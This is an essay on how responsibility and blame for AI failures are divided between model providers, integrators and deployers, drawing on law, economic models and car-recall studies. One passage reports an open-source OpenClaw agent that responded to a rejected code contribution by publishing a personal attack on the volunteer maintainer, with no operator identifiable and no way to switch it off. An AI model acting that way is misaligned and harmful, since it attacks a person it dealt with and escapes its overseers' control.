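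One interview participant also described how her team avoided a risky customer without fixing the problem. The client had asked for software to track the movements of garment workers, whose shifts ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The participant feared that the system would count their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew, but the client was still free to hire someone else.

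This is good evidence that people inside AI companies can sincerely believe that safety is another firm's responsibility, but weaker evidence that fear of blame causes the belief. The translation engineer's remarks struck Widder and Nafus as statements of fact, not excuses, so he might have thought the same even if nobody blamed suppliers. The sample is also small and not random. The interviews took place before ChatGPT made model providers famous, and companies that expect news coverage may organise their work differently.

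Open-source software can spread responsibility even more thinly. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its supply chain has five layers: the framework's developers, model providers, add-on developers, platforms and the people who run the program. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone use the software and disclaims all liability.

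In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent. OpenClaw's developers had no central switch to turn the agent off and could not revoke the rights that the licence gave users. About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw took the agent's side.

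Nguyen and colleagues checked OpenClaw for 20 conditions that each make it impossible to hold anyone to account, and found 17. In their assessment, OpenAI supplied the project's core reasoning ability but bore no accountability for what happened downstream. They relied on three public documents. They also deliberately chose an extremely autonomous system, so an ordinary chatbot would probably meet fewer of the conditions. OpenClaw shows how completely responsibility can be lost along a supply chain. But the researchers found no sign of profit pressure, and the MIT licence is decades older than AI agents, so OpenClaw is not a case of a company calculating that distance would be cheaper than safety.

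### How the law changes the choice

The law partly determines the gap between the blame for knowing about a risk and the blame for not knowing. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that regulation normally assumes the people responsible for an activity know its risks and can control them. An AI supply chain separates this knowledge from control. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the firms that use it know their own purposes but may not know its weaknesses. Some risks appear only when several firms' technologies interact, so no firm knows about them beforehand.

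If a supplier is liable only for what it actually knew, it gains by not asking. If it is liable for what it should have known, ignorance protects it only when reasonable. Under strict liability, where the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, the supplier's knowledge makes little difference. Suppose the provider in the example bears 35 percent of the blame whether or not it inspected the product. Its expected loss without policing is $175,000. Policing halves that loss, saving $87,500, which is well above what policing costs.

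The same distinction affects information sharing. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, called on deployers to tell upstream developers about the actual effects of their systems so that the developers could adjust them. A developer liable only for what it actually knows would have reason to fear these reports, because what it learned could make it liable.

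Colorado's new law gives providers reasons both for and against keeping their distance. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires courts hearing certain discrimination claims to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters, so it would not apply to the Hearthline fire. But if Hearthline used the same model to rank job applicants, and the provider had marketed the model for hiring, the provider could share liability for discrimination. Neither company could use an indemnity to escape liability for its own part in the discrimination, because the law makes such clauses void.

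But the provider is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or otherwise arranged. If the provider's documents ruled out hiring and it had met its disclosure duties, Hearthline would bear the liability and could even be bound by an indemnity. The law also excludes a component maker from the definition of a developer if another firm built the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge", which gives makers a reason not to ask how their components are used. A chatbot can be exempt if nobody intends or sells it for decisions the law covers and its usage policy forbids that use. The exemption does not expressly require anyone to enforce that policy.

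Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that the ban on shifting risk by contract may lead companies to test their systems and improve their internal controls. It also expects developers to define intended uses more clearly in their contracts, to limit their exposure. The law also makes it harder to supply systems unbranded, because after an unfavourable decision the deployer must tell the person affected how to request details that include the name of the system's developer. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

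The EU AI Act contains a similar exit. A company takes over the provider's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must still cooperate and share technical information, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm that knows most about the system can therefore avoid the duty to help by adding a sentence to its terms. Makers of general-purpose models do have a separate duty to give documentation to the firms that build on those models. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation, as Goodwin notes, so the rules for high-risk systems have had little chance to change anyone's behaviour.

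The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, leaves providers less room to keep their distance. It treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defects that injure people or damage private property. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and no contract can exclude liability towards the injured person. When several firms are liable, that person can claim the full amount from any of them. The firm that pays may recover money from the others, so indemnities keep some value. But a provider whose customer has gone bankrupt could have to bear the full amount itself.

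Even here, Hearthline's provider would have arguments against being held responsible. A component maker can escape liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product, as it would if an integrator's software fetched the wrong page of the manual. The directive's preamble also distinguishes software from information, which is not a product, so a court would have to decide how to classify a chatbot's wrong answer. And the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so people harmed by something like OpenClaw have fewer firms to sue.

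### Whether a disclaimer persuades anyone

The main reply to the pessimistic view is that a provider cannot set its own share of the blame. A contract settles what two companies owe each other, but a hospital that reads about the fire while choosing a model is not party to that contract and can still blame the provider. German consumers, for example, did not accept Burger King's attempt to blame individual restaurants.

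Some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed expected the same. One said his company had cancelled a contract after news reports about a customer's unethical use of its software, because the public's view of a company's morals directly affects its profits. Another thought that big companies with large research budgets must answer even for unintended effects. Widder and Nafus conclude that developers expect blame when other people believe the problem was within the developers' control, whether or not the developers agree. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each firm can plausibly blame another, but adds that problems that began elsewhere in the chain still damage firms' reputations.

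However, this reply supports policing only if most of the blame survives distancing. Suppose that $40,000 of the provider's $100,000 in expected blame is legal liability and $60,000 is lost trust. Terms that cost $10,000 and removed all the legal liability, but none of the lost trust, would bring a net gain of $30,000, three times the gain from policing. The provider would then have no reason to police as well, because halving the remaining $60,000 would save only $30,000, less than the $40,000 cost of policing. Policing would be worth adding only if more than $80,000 of the original blame remained.

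Blame that reaches a provider may also produce the wrong response. The company cancelled its contract out of concern for its reputation, but the customer may have continued with other software.

People may assign blame according to who seems to have had control and resources, which experiments with mock jurors can help to test. If they do, distancing should give the most protection to obscure component suppliers. It should give the least to a famous provider that hosts its own model and can read the conversations, since few people would believe that such a company was unable to act.

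## The view that blame is too diffuse to change anyone's behaviour

Policing and distancing both cost money, so a provider that expects very little blame will do neither. In the running example, a provider that took all the blame for one customer's failures would expect to lose $500,000 a year. Policing pays only if the provider's share of that loss is above 16 percent. Distancing costs $10,000 and removes three quarters of the share, so it pays only if the share is above about 2.7 percent. A provider with a smaller share behaves as it would if nobody blamed suppliers.

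There are two reasons to expect a provider to receive so little blame. The public may blame AI companies in general, so that each one suffers only slightly for its own carelessness. Or the public may blame the deployer and never think about its suppliers. The same loss can't be both spread across the industry and borne by the deployer alone, but either outcome would give a provider little reason to be more careful.

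### Five providers, one reputation

Suppose five providers sell similar models, and buyers cannot tell whose model was inside a failed product. Buyers trust all five a little less, so the expected loss of $500,000 is split equally, at $100,000 each. The provider that supplied the model could halve the risk by policing its customer. That would save the industry $250,000 but save the provider only $50,000, so it would not police the customer if doing so cost $60,000.

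The other four providers face the same choice about their own customers. If all five policed one such customer each, every provider would spend $60,000 and save $250,000. But each would do even better by leaving the work to the others, so without something like a common standard, none of them does it.

This result is fragile, because with four equal providers instead of five, all of them would police. Any provider that bears more than 24 percent of the loss (60 ÷ 250) gains from policing. A market leader has more sales to lose than its rivals, so it might police out of self-interest. Akimitsu's figure for the leading provider on OpenRouter, 19 percent, is slightly below the 24 percent threshold, although it covers only one platform.

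A small chance of tracing failures would also be enough to make policing worthwhile. Suppose buyers have a 10 percent chance of finding out whose model failed, and then blame only that provider. Its expected share of the loss rises from 20 to 28 percent, so policing saves it $70,000, more than the $60,000 cost. Free-riding is harder to prevent when policing is expensive. If policing cost $150,000, buyers would need to identify the provider half the time.

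### How a group's past affects its members

In these calculations, the amount of trust a failure destroys is fixed. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (working paper 1993, final version 1996) explains how that amount depends on the group's past behaviour. Its main example is corruption, but the same reasoning applies to product quality.

In each period, a buyer meets a supplier and decides whether to trust it with a valuable task or give it a less valuable one where cheating does less damage. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who cheat when it benefits them. The buyer may or may not learn that a supplier has cheated before. A clean record is therefore only partial evidence of honesty, so the buyer also considers how suppliers in general behave.

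Suppose 30 percent of AI providers are always careful, 10 percent are always careless and 60 percent are opportunists. Each year, a tenth of providers leave the market and new ones replace them. A buyer has a 50 percent chance of discovering a provider's careless past, and trusts a provider with a clean record only if the chance of careful work is at least 75 percent. By Tirole's formulas, a provider with a clean record has a 94 percent chance of being careful if the opportunists are all careful, and a 44 percent chance if they are all careless. Buyers therefore trust a clean record only in the first case.

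Opportunists respond to that trust. Suppose carelessness saves a provider $40 million a year and buyers' trust is worth $100 million a year. In the trusted industry, a provider that cuts corners gains $40 million now and has a 50 percent chance of losing $100 million next year. Allowing for impatience and the chance of leaving the market, that expected loss is worth about $43 million today, so being careful is slightly more profitable. In the distrusted industry, providers have no trust to lose, so all those that can cut corners do. Both industries can stay as they are indefinitely, even though they contain the same kinds of firm.

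A single bad year can turn the good industry into the bad one. Suppose a rush to release products makes every opportunist careless for a year. In this version of the model, further lapses do not raise the chance of discovery, so those providers have no reason to reform. Even if every new opportunist were careful, buyers would not trust a clean record again until the seventh year. By cutting corners, a provider that enters in the first year can save $40 million a year during the six years of distrust, which is worth $168 million today. The trust it would put at risk after that is worth at most $135 million, so it cuts corners too. The next year's entrants face the same choice, and the distrust never ends. Tirole shows that a short crackdown can fail for the same reason, because buyers need to see several clean years in a row.

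Each supplier in this model is too small to change the group's average, so none behaves well for the group's sake. A supplier is careful only to protect its own record, and the group's past determines how much a clean record is worth. In the example, opportunists would stop being careful even in the trusted industry if the chance of discovery fell below 47 percent. Tirole's model therefore supports the diffuse-blame view where traceability is poor or where scandals have already destroyed the public's trust. In a trusted industry with reasonably good records, it predicts that shared blame does change behaviour.

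Tirole also considers buyers who know nothing about individuals, such as a car buyer who doesn't know who assembled the car. The manufacturer does know, and can fire careless workers. This arrangement resembles a provider and its deployers more than a group of rival providers, which can't expel one another from the market.

### When a shared reputation raises quality

Pooling can also make firms work harder. Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, study producers with different costs of making a good product. Buyers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0. Experts recognise some of the good products, which then sell for 1. Every other product sells at a price equal to the chance that it is good, given what buyers know about its producer or its group. A producer makes the effort if

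cost of effort ≤ e × (1 − μ)

where e is the chance that experts recognise a good product and μ is the price of an unrecognised one.

A good reputation weakens this incentive, because a producer that already gets a high price gains little from recognition. When producers share a reputation, those with high costs free-ride and lower the shared reputation, μ. Recognition is then worth more, so the producers with low costs try harder.

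The result reverses if only bad products come to light. A producer then makes the effort if it costs less than e × μ, because exposure would reduce its price to zero. Free-riders still lower μ, but this now leaves every producer with less to protect. The table applies the formulas to producers whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with e set at two thirds.

| What comes to light | Good products, separate reputations | Good products, one shared reputation |
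|---|---|---|
| Good products only | 45% | 50% |
| Bad products only | 67% at best, 0% at worst | 50% |

The zero arises because a producer has no reputation to protect when buyers expect nothing from it. In this example, a single shared reputation avoids that problem, but its best case is lower.

News about AI products mostly resembles the second row, because nobody reports that a chatbot gave correct advice about, for example, a gas heater. The case in which pooling reliably helps is therefore probably less relevant, although published safety tests do reveal some good news.

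Shared reputations also tend to break up. The producers with the lowest costs would earn more under their own names, so they leave unless the group pays them to stay. *The Incentive Properties of Collective Reputation* (2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, describes this problem. One remedy in the later paper is a club that charges every member a fee and pays a bonus for each product that experts recognise. Without such payments, the most careful AI providers have a reason to set themselves apart, for instance by publishing test results. If buyers believe those results, blame becomes less pooled.

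Neeman and colleagues found two situations in which a shared name strengthens incentives. In their model, only competent firms can improve their products by investing, and buyers remember the last two sales.

If making a good product takes rare know-how, one good product proves that a firm is competent. A firm with its own name then has less reason to maintain quality, because one bad product won't change buyers' minds. When two firms share a name, buyers who see a good product still suspect that the other firm is incompetent, so a bad product damages the shared reputation. Sharing a name therefore strengthens the incentive to maintain quality if buyers start with a high opinion of the firms.

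When the challenge is quality control, one bad product proves that a firm is incompetent, and a firm that sells under its own name may give up trying. If two firms share a name, the failure might have been the other firm's, so a good product can still win buyers back. This helps if buyers start with a low opinion of the firms.

In both situations, the firms must not care too much about the future, because patient firms are more tempted to rely on each other's later efforts. In the 2016 draft, the proof for the know-how case covers firms that value next period's profit at no more than a third of this period's. Neeman and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable where firms seldom make investment decisions. It probably doesn't fit model providers well, because they update their products every few months.

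A third benefit of pooling is that buyers get more information. According to *The Economics of Collective Brands*, a small firm may sell too little for buyers to learn much about it, and a shared brand gives buyers a longer record to judge. That could help small integrators, but a large model provider already has thousands of customers.

### When nobody looks past the deployer

People can pool blame among providers only if they think about providers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along the chain a firm can see. The firm may not know who contributed beyond that limit or what they did. Hearthline knows its integrator and perhaps the model provider, but probably not the firms that supplied the training data. A provider that sells through a reseller may never have heard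 of Hearthline.

Lawyers and computer scientists have long discussed the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for something that many people produced. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain* recounts that scholars had recognised computing as a troublesome case by the 1990s. A review of the Cobbe paper in the online law journal Jotwell adds that regulators often cannot fairly hold any single company accountable.

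System prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, are an example. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but can see only those. Suppose the provider tells its model to sound reassuring, and the integrator tells it to keep answers under 30 words. Each instruction is harmless by itself, but together they might make the chatbot leave out a warning about gas. Neither firm could discover this from its own instructions.

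The horizon weakens a provider's incentives in two ways. People who can't see past the deployer won't blame the provider, and a provider that can't see its customers' products will struggle to police them even if it wants to. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation". They suggest dividing responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, but someone would have to find those things out.

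*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, the stakeholder analysis that described a "nobody's fault" environment, includes an invented case in which hospitals blame the wrong firm. One company's model transcribes doctors' speech into patients' electronic records. A second company's model uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that improves its model overall but makes it worse at recognising some medical terms in certain accents. The sepsis model then underestimates some patients' risk, and several hospitals decline to renew their contracts with its maker. The speech company keeps its customers and may never learn that its update caused the problem.

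The sepsis company has a strong incentive to improve its product, but it could spend months testing a model that isn't at fault. The speech company has no incentive to change anything. A hospital that switches to another sepsis model may get the same errors if the new model reads the same faulty records.

With fewer firms, the fault would be easier to find, but blame might be no easier to assign. A company that owned the whole system could trace the error internally, but it would have little incentive to admit fault and could blame the hospital's staff for setting up the product badly. If one company made both models and another owned the records software, the software's owner could monitor both models and might notice the change.

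The hospital is hypothetical, and blame does sometimes reach a supplier beyond the deployer. One example in the same analysis is the faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike that grounded millions of travellers in July 2024. Most of those travellers had probably never heard of CrowdStrike, but Delta Air Lines sued it for hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike a single wrong answer about a heater, a failure that affects many customers on the same day points to a common supplier. The horizon therefore probably protects providers best from scattered failures, which may be the most common kind.

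### A provider that takes no blame

Even if blame never reached providers, they might invest in safety because customers pay more for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one provider and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers' questions. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Everyone maximises profit, and they move in this order:

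1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting training data.
2. Each agency negotiates separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Tsoy assumes that accidents hurt only the agencies, and that the provider faces no legal liability or direct loss of reputation. Tsoy's reason is that a provider is hard to hold directly responsible because it doesn't fully control how its customers train and deploy the model.

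The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the provider can claim part of the saving in its fee. Suppose there are ten agencies, each pays a flat subscription, and negotiation gives the provider half of any gain. A safety improvement that saves each agency $1,000 is worth $10,000 to the industry but earns the provider only $5,000. If the improvement costs $7,000, the provider won't make it. The agencies would be willing to cover the $2,000 shortfall together, but Tsoy finds that separate negotiations do not produce that payment.

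This shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider needs four times as much data to double its contribution to safety. By Tsoy's formulas, it then collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies still add safety training of their own.

Tsoy also finds that the agencies do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Each agency aims for a certain total level of safety, so when the provider does less, the agencies do more and the total stays the same. The provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without making the chatbots more dangerous. Safety falls short only if the best level of provider investment would exceed the agencies' target.

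The provider invests more when there are more agencies, since it can charge all of them for the same improvement. Adding rival providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, provided that switching is difficult.

These results suggest that providers may take considerable care even if blame has no effect on them, because they sell to deployers that do suffer from accidents. But this motive applies only to harm that costs deployers money. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

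### If some blame does reach the provider

In an appendix, Tsoy relaxes the assumption for legal liability. If the law moves part of the agencies' liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's safety investment changes. Adding new liability to the existing liability makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes the business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it. The first effect is stronger if safety work can prevent most of the new cost. The provider also starts to negotiate how much safety work each agency does, as well as the fee, which is a mild form of policing.

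Tsoy does not extend this to reputation, so what follows is inference. Lost trust probably acts more like new liability than a transfer, because when a hospital avoids the provider after an agency's accident, the agency does not regain the customers it lost. If so, blame should increase safety investment when careful work would have prevented it, and reduce investment when it arrives no matter how careful everyone was.

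An example with invented numbers suggests the size of these effects. Suppose the most any customer would pay for an agency's service is $60 above its basic cost, preventable accidents would cost the agency $2 per sale if nobody did extra safety work, and doubling the safety work halves that accident cost. In Tsoy's formulas, the agencies' target for total safety then rises with the square root of the product of the two dollar amounts, here 60 × 2.

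If accidents also cost the provider $1 per sale through a loss of trust that safety work could prevent, the product becomes 60 × 3 and the target rises by 22 percent. If the loss is instead $6 per sale and safety work could not prevent it, the product becomes 54 × 2 and the target falls by 5 percent.

Pooling would shrink the benefit. If five providers shared the $1 equally, each would count only 20 cents of it when negotiating with its own customers, and the target would rise by about 5 percent instead of 22.

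## What car recalls show about blame between makers and suppliers

Car recalls can test these arguments against real losses. Recalls have public dates, many carmakers and parts suppliers are listed companies, and suppliers make about 70 percent of an average car. The carmaker is comparable to Hearthline because its name is on the product, and a parts supplier is comparable to the model provider. If suppliers bear some of the blame or lost sales from a large recall, their share prices should fall.

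### What a recall costs the carmaker's suppliers

Suppliers' share prices fall slightly, on average, when a carmaker they sell to announces a large recall. *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) examines 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each that 11 carmakers announced between 2010 and 2016. It matches each recall with the listed suppliers that sold parts to that carmaker, giving 896 pairs across 46 suppliers. On the day of the announcement, a supplier's shares returned on average 0.40 percent less than expected.

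The average supplier loses about $8 million in value per recall. Suppliers can expect about three such recalls among their customers each year, so Pupovac and colleagues put the annual loss at 1.15 percent of a supplier's value, or $23 million. The average carmaker in the sample bought from 33 suppliers, which together would lose roughly $260 million from one recall.

The evidence is weaker than 896 independent pairs would provide. All the suppliers in a recall react to the same news on the same day, so the sample is closer to 27 independent observations. The average was also negative over the three days around the announcement, but it was no longer statistically significant.

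The losses varied with what investors knew about a supplier's customers. American law requires a listed company to report its sales to any customer that provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but the accounting standard conflicts with the law, and many companies disclose nothing. Suppliers that had voluntarily disclosed customer information the previous year did 0.86 percentage points better over the three days. Correcting for the fact that suppliers choose whether to disclose raises the estimate to 1.70 points.

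In 223 of the pairs, the supplier had reported how much of its revenue came from the recalling carmaker. Each extra percentage point was associated with a further fall of about 0.04 points, although this estimate is less certain. By these estimates, a supplier that reported getting 10 percent of its revenue from the carmaker would do about 0.45 points better than one that reported no figure, while one that reported 30 percent would do about 0.38 points worse. Pupovac and colleagues put the break-even point at 21 percent.

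These results look more like demand contagion than blame. Pupovac and colleagues left out every recall that the news media or the safety regulator attributed to a supplier's defective part, because investors would then concentrate on the firm that made it, so the suppliers in the sample had little to be blamed for. The researchers' explanation is that investors expected the carmaker to sell fewer cars and buy fewer parts, which fits the finding that suppliers that depended more on the carmaker lost more.

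The severity of the recalls also suggests that investors were not reacting to public anger. Doubling the number of vehicles was associated with a further fall of about 0.55 points, but reports of injuries or deaths, which should have mattered if investors were reacting to anger, made no statistically significant difference. The estimate for injuries is negative but too imprecise to rule out some effect.

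Suppliers also lost about 2.3 points less when the fault was in software, which a carmaker can often correct over the internet. Suppliers of a chatbot that an integrator can fix within hours may likewise lose less. But the sample had only 27 recalls, so the estimate could depend on a handful of them.

By the estimate for revenue dependence, a model provider that earned 0.1 percent of its revenue from one deployer would lose only about 0.004 percent of its value to demand contagion if that deployer failed.

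### When a supplier made the faulty part

*The Effects of Regulatory Investigation, Supplier Defect, and Product Age* (Astvansh and Eshghi, 2022) examined whether investors react differently to a car recall when a supplier, rather than the carmaker, made the defective part. Recalls lowered the carmaker's value by 0.22 percent on average, or $81 million. The fall was larger when the regulator's investigation was longer and smaller when the product was older. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, it did not depend on whether the carmaker or a supplier had made the defective part.

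This result may mean that a carmaker cannot pass its blame to a supplier, or that investors were mostly counting repair bills, which the carmaker has to pay first in either case. The study measured only the carmaker's shares, so it cannot show whether the supplier took additional blame.

*Who Is to Blame?*, a student research poster by Edwards from the University of Tennessee, describes a survey experiment in which ordinary people read about a recall of faulty sensors by an invented carmaker, Omega Motors. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either Omega or an outside supplier had made the part, and the cause was either negligence or ignorance. Participants divided the blame and said how the recall changed their view of Omega and their willingness to buy its cars. They then imagined being jurors in a lawsuit by injured owners and the families of those who had died.

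Omega's reputation suffered about as much no matter who had made the part, but participants recommended lower damages against Omega when the supplier had made it. Their willingness to buy also differed, but the direction of that result is unclear because the poster states its prediction in two opposite ways. The poster gives no sample size, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a supplier's involvement may reduce a brand's legal liability without restoring the public's trust.

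The same experiment partly supports the idea that a firm can suffer for having known about a danger. Negligence hurt Omega's reputation and sales prospects more than ignorance did, but it made no significant difference to the damages.

In *Corporate Social 'Irresponsibility'*, Muralidharan and Bapuji study recalls of products that firms in several countries helped design, make and sell. Consumers were biased in favour of the company whose brand was on the product, which suggests that less visible firms can end up with more of the blame. The researchers worry that global firms may respond to recalls in ethically questionable ways to avoid being held responsible. In AI, the supplier is often the more famous firm, so the bias might protect OpenAI more than Hearthline.

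### Takata and the carmakers that trusted it

The best-known case of a supplier at fault is Takata, a Japanese company that was once the second-largest maker of airbags. Some of its inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas, could explode and injure the people in the car. *The Network Effects of a Major Product Recall*, a working paper by Sutton-Brady and Leek, reports 23 deaths and 200 serious injuries by 2018.

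American drivers began complaining about ruptured airbags in 2001. Honda and Takata dismissed the first reported injury, in 2004, as a one-off. Takata found cracks in the firing assembly in tests that year but hid the results from Honda, its biggest customer. In 2008 Honda recalled 4,000 vehicles after its own investigation. Takata blamed incorrect handling that had let moisture in, and did not warn its other customers. The first deaths followed in 2009.

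Other carmakers, including Toyota, Nissan and BMW, joined the recall by 2013. Honda ended its relationship with Takata in 2015, after finding that Takata had falsified test data, and Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Nissan soon did the same. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017. By then 18 carmakers had to recall a total of more than 100 million vehicles, and some hired private investigators to find the owners of the most dangerous cars.

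Takata's collapse shows that an upstream firm few drivers had heard of can be ruined once investigators trace a fault to it. But Takata suffered for its own misconduct, so its collapse isn't a case of reputational spillover onto a supplier. The carmakers are a better example of innocent firms that suffered for someone else's failure, though Honda, which dismissed the problem early on, was less innocent than the rest. It is still unclear how much investors punished the carmakers, and Pupovac and colleagues list the reaction of the carmakers' shareholders as a question for future research.

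The prospect of ruin did not make Takata careful. Sutton-Brady and Leek report that employees described being forced to destroy bad test results, and that Takata kept using a propellant that no other airbag maker used. Delay probably weakened the deterrent. Honda dropped Takata eleven years after the hidden tests, and at a 10 percent discount rate, a loss eleven years away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Concealment could postpone the loss further, and a manager might expect to have left the company by then.

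Honda was an experienced engineering company, but it was badly placed to police Takata, its airbag supplier. The two companies had worked together on airbags for about 30 years and tested them jointly. Sutton-Brady and Leek think this history led Honda to believe Takata's explanations for too long. AI deployers know far less about how a model works internally than Honda knew about airbags, and most have to rely on what the provider tells them.

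### How the Volkswagen scandal spread

Blame can also reach the rivals of the company at fault. In September 2015 the American environmental regulator accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) used the scandal to measure how much one firm's misconduct damaged other firms' reputations. The other German brands sold in the United States were BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart.

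Comparing sales before and after the scandal does not isolate that damage, because some people who would have bought a Volkswagen bought a BMW instead. Bachmann and colleagues first compared the change in sales at the other German makers with the change at non-German makers. They then built a model of how households choose cars, using survey data on each buyer's second-choice car. They used the model to estimate how many buyers left Volkswagen for its German rivals, and to separate them from buyers who had turned against German cars.

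The damage to reputation alone cut the other German makers' annual American sales by 34.6 percent. It lowered the average value consumers placed on one of their vehicles by $2,057. Buyers leaving Volkswagen raised these makers' sales by 11.0 percent, so the net fall was 23.5 percent. The 34.6 percent figure was not observed directly and depends on the model of consumer choice.

Positive sentiment towards the other German carmakers fell by 3.5 percentage points, according to Insurance Journal (2019), but Google searches about whether they had cheated did not jump. Bachmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the damage came from the carmakers' shared reputation rather than from a reasonable suspicion that BMW and Mercedes were cheating too. German carmakers had themselves encouraged buyers to think of them as a group by advertising "German engineering".

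Later events complicate this interpretation. Barth, Eckert and colleagues (2021) note in *Spillover Effects from the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* that investigators eventually connected almost every major carmaker to some emissions irregularity. A wary buyer in 2015 could therefore have been right, even if for the wrong reasons. But non-German makers were also implicated, so the irregularities do not easily explain why American buyers turned against German brands in particular.

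If the estimate is even roughly right, a collective reputation can be worth a great deal of money, and a single firm can destroy much of that value. Bachmann and colleagues see a free-riding problem, as the diffuse-blame view would predict. The harm to rivals was large, but a rival such as BMW could not have prevented it by building its own cars more carefully. Bachmann and colleagues did not examine whether any carmaker changed its behaviour.

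The Volkswagen emissions scandal also lowered the share prices of the company's suppliers. Jacobs and Singhal (2020), in *Shareholder Value Effects of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal on the Automotive Ecosystem*, found that shares of companies selling parts or materials directly to Volkswagen fell 2.69 percent on average in the following week, and those of European suppliers fell 5.52 percent. Suppliers that depended more on Volkswagen lost more. Shares of parts makers with no identified link to Volkswagen rose, presumably because investors expected Volkswagen's rivals to sell more cars.

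Suppliers of engine and emissions components did worse than suppliers of other parts. The extra loss could reflect suspicion that these firms had helped with the cheating, the risk of lawsuits against them, or investors' expectation that diesel engines in particular would sell badly. The comparison does not show which of these explanations is right.

Barth and colleagues looked at 101 car-industry suppliers worldwide and found no statistically significant average fall in their shares. Their sample included firms that did not supply Volkswagen, so losses at some companies probably cancelled out gains at others. They did find significant losses among European suppliers. Across the whole group, suppliers' abnormal losses over the first few days came to 12.6 billion euros, nearly half of the 27.4 billion that Volkswagen lost.

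Ordinary recalls hurt rivals too, but far less. Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis tracked complaints about Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler on more than 1,000 websites over 18 months. Kromer (2015) reports in *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms* that a recall by one Japanese maker produced more complaints about the others, even though their cars were not part of it. Those complaints erased an average of $7.3 million from a rival's market value over six days, a tiny amount for companies of this size.

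Toyota's recalls had the opposite effect on Chrysler, which received fewer complaints and gained sales and market value for a time. In both studies, buyers seem to have grouped carmakers by country. A recall of a top-selling model also hurt a smaller rival more than the smaller rival's recall hurt the top seller. If AI buyers think similarly, a failure at the best-known provider would most hurt lesser-known providers that people see as similar to it, and might help those they see as different.

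### Why the studies disagree

*The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, found that recalls had no statistically significant average effect on the shares of even the carmaker that announced them. It covered 201 American recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016, and the result held for every period tested, from two days to eleven. Whether the economy was growing or in recession made no significant difference.

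Stephan compares this with two earlier studies. In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported an average loss of 2.48 percent over eleven days, and losses for competitors too. Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reworked the same data. After they removed recalls that overlapped with others, 29 remained, and the average loss fell to an insignificant 0.31 percent. Competitors showed no significant loss either.

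| Study | Whose shares | Recalls | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | Recalling carmaker | 63 | −2.48% over 11 days |
| Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly | Recalling carmaker | 29 | −0.31% over 11 days (not significant) |
| Stephan | Recalling carmaker | 201 | +0.30% over 11 days (not significant) |
| Astvansh and Eshghi | Recalling carmaker | not stated | −0.22% |
| Pupovac and colleagues | Suppliers | 27 | −0.40% on the day |

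Part of the disagreement is about method. If a carmaker announces two recalls within a few weeks, its share price may still reflect the first when researchers measure the effect of the second. The size of the recalls also matters, since more than half of Stephan's involved fewer than 500,000 vehicles, while Pupovac and colleagues included only those of a million or more. Stephan also suggests that recalls are now so common that investors already price them in, and that carmakers have learned to handle them better.

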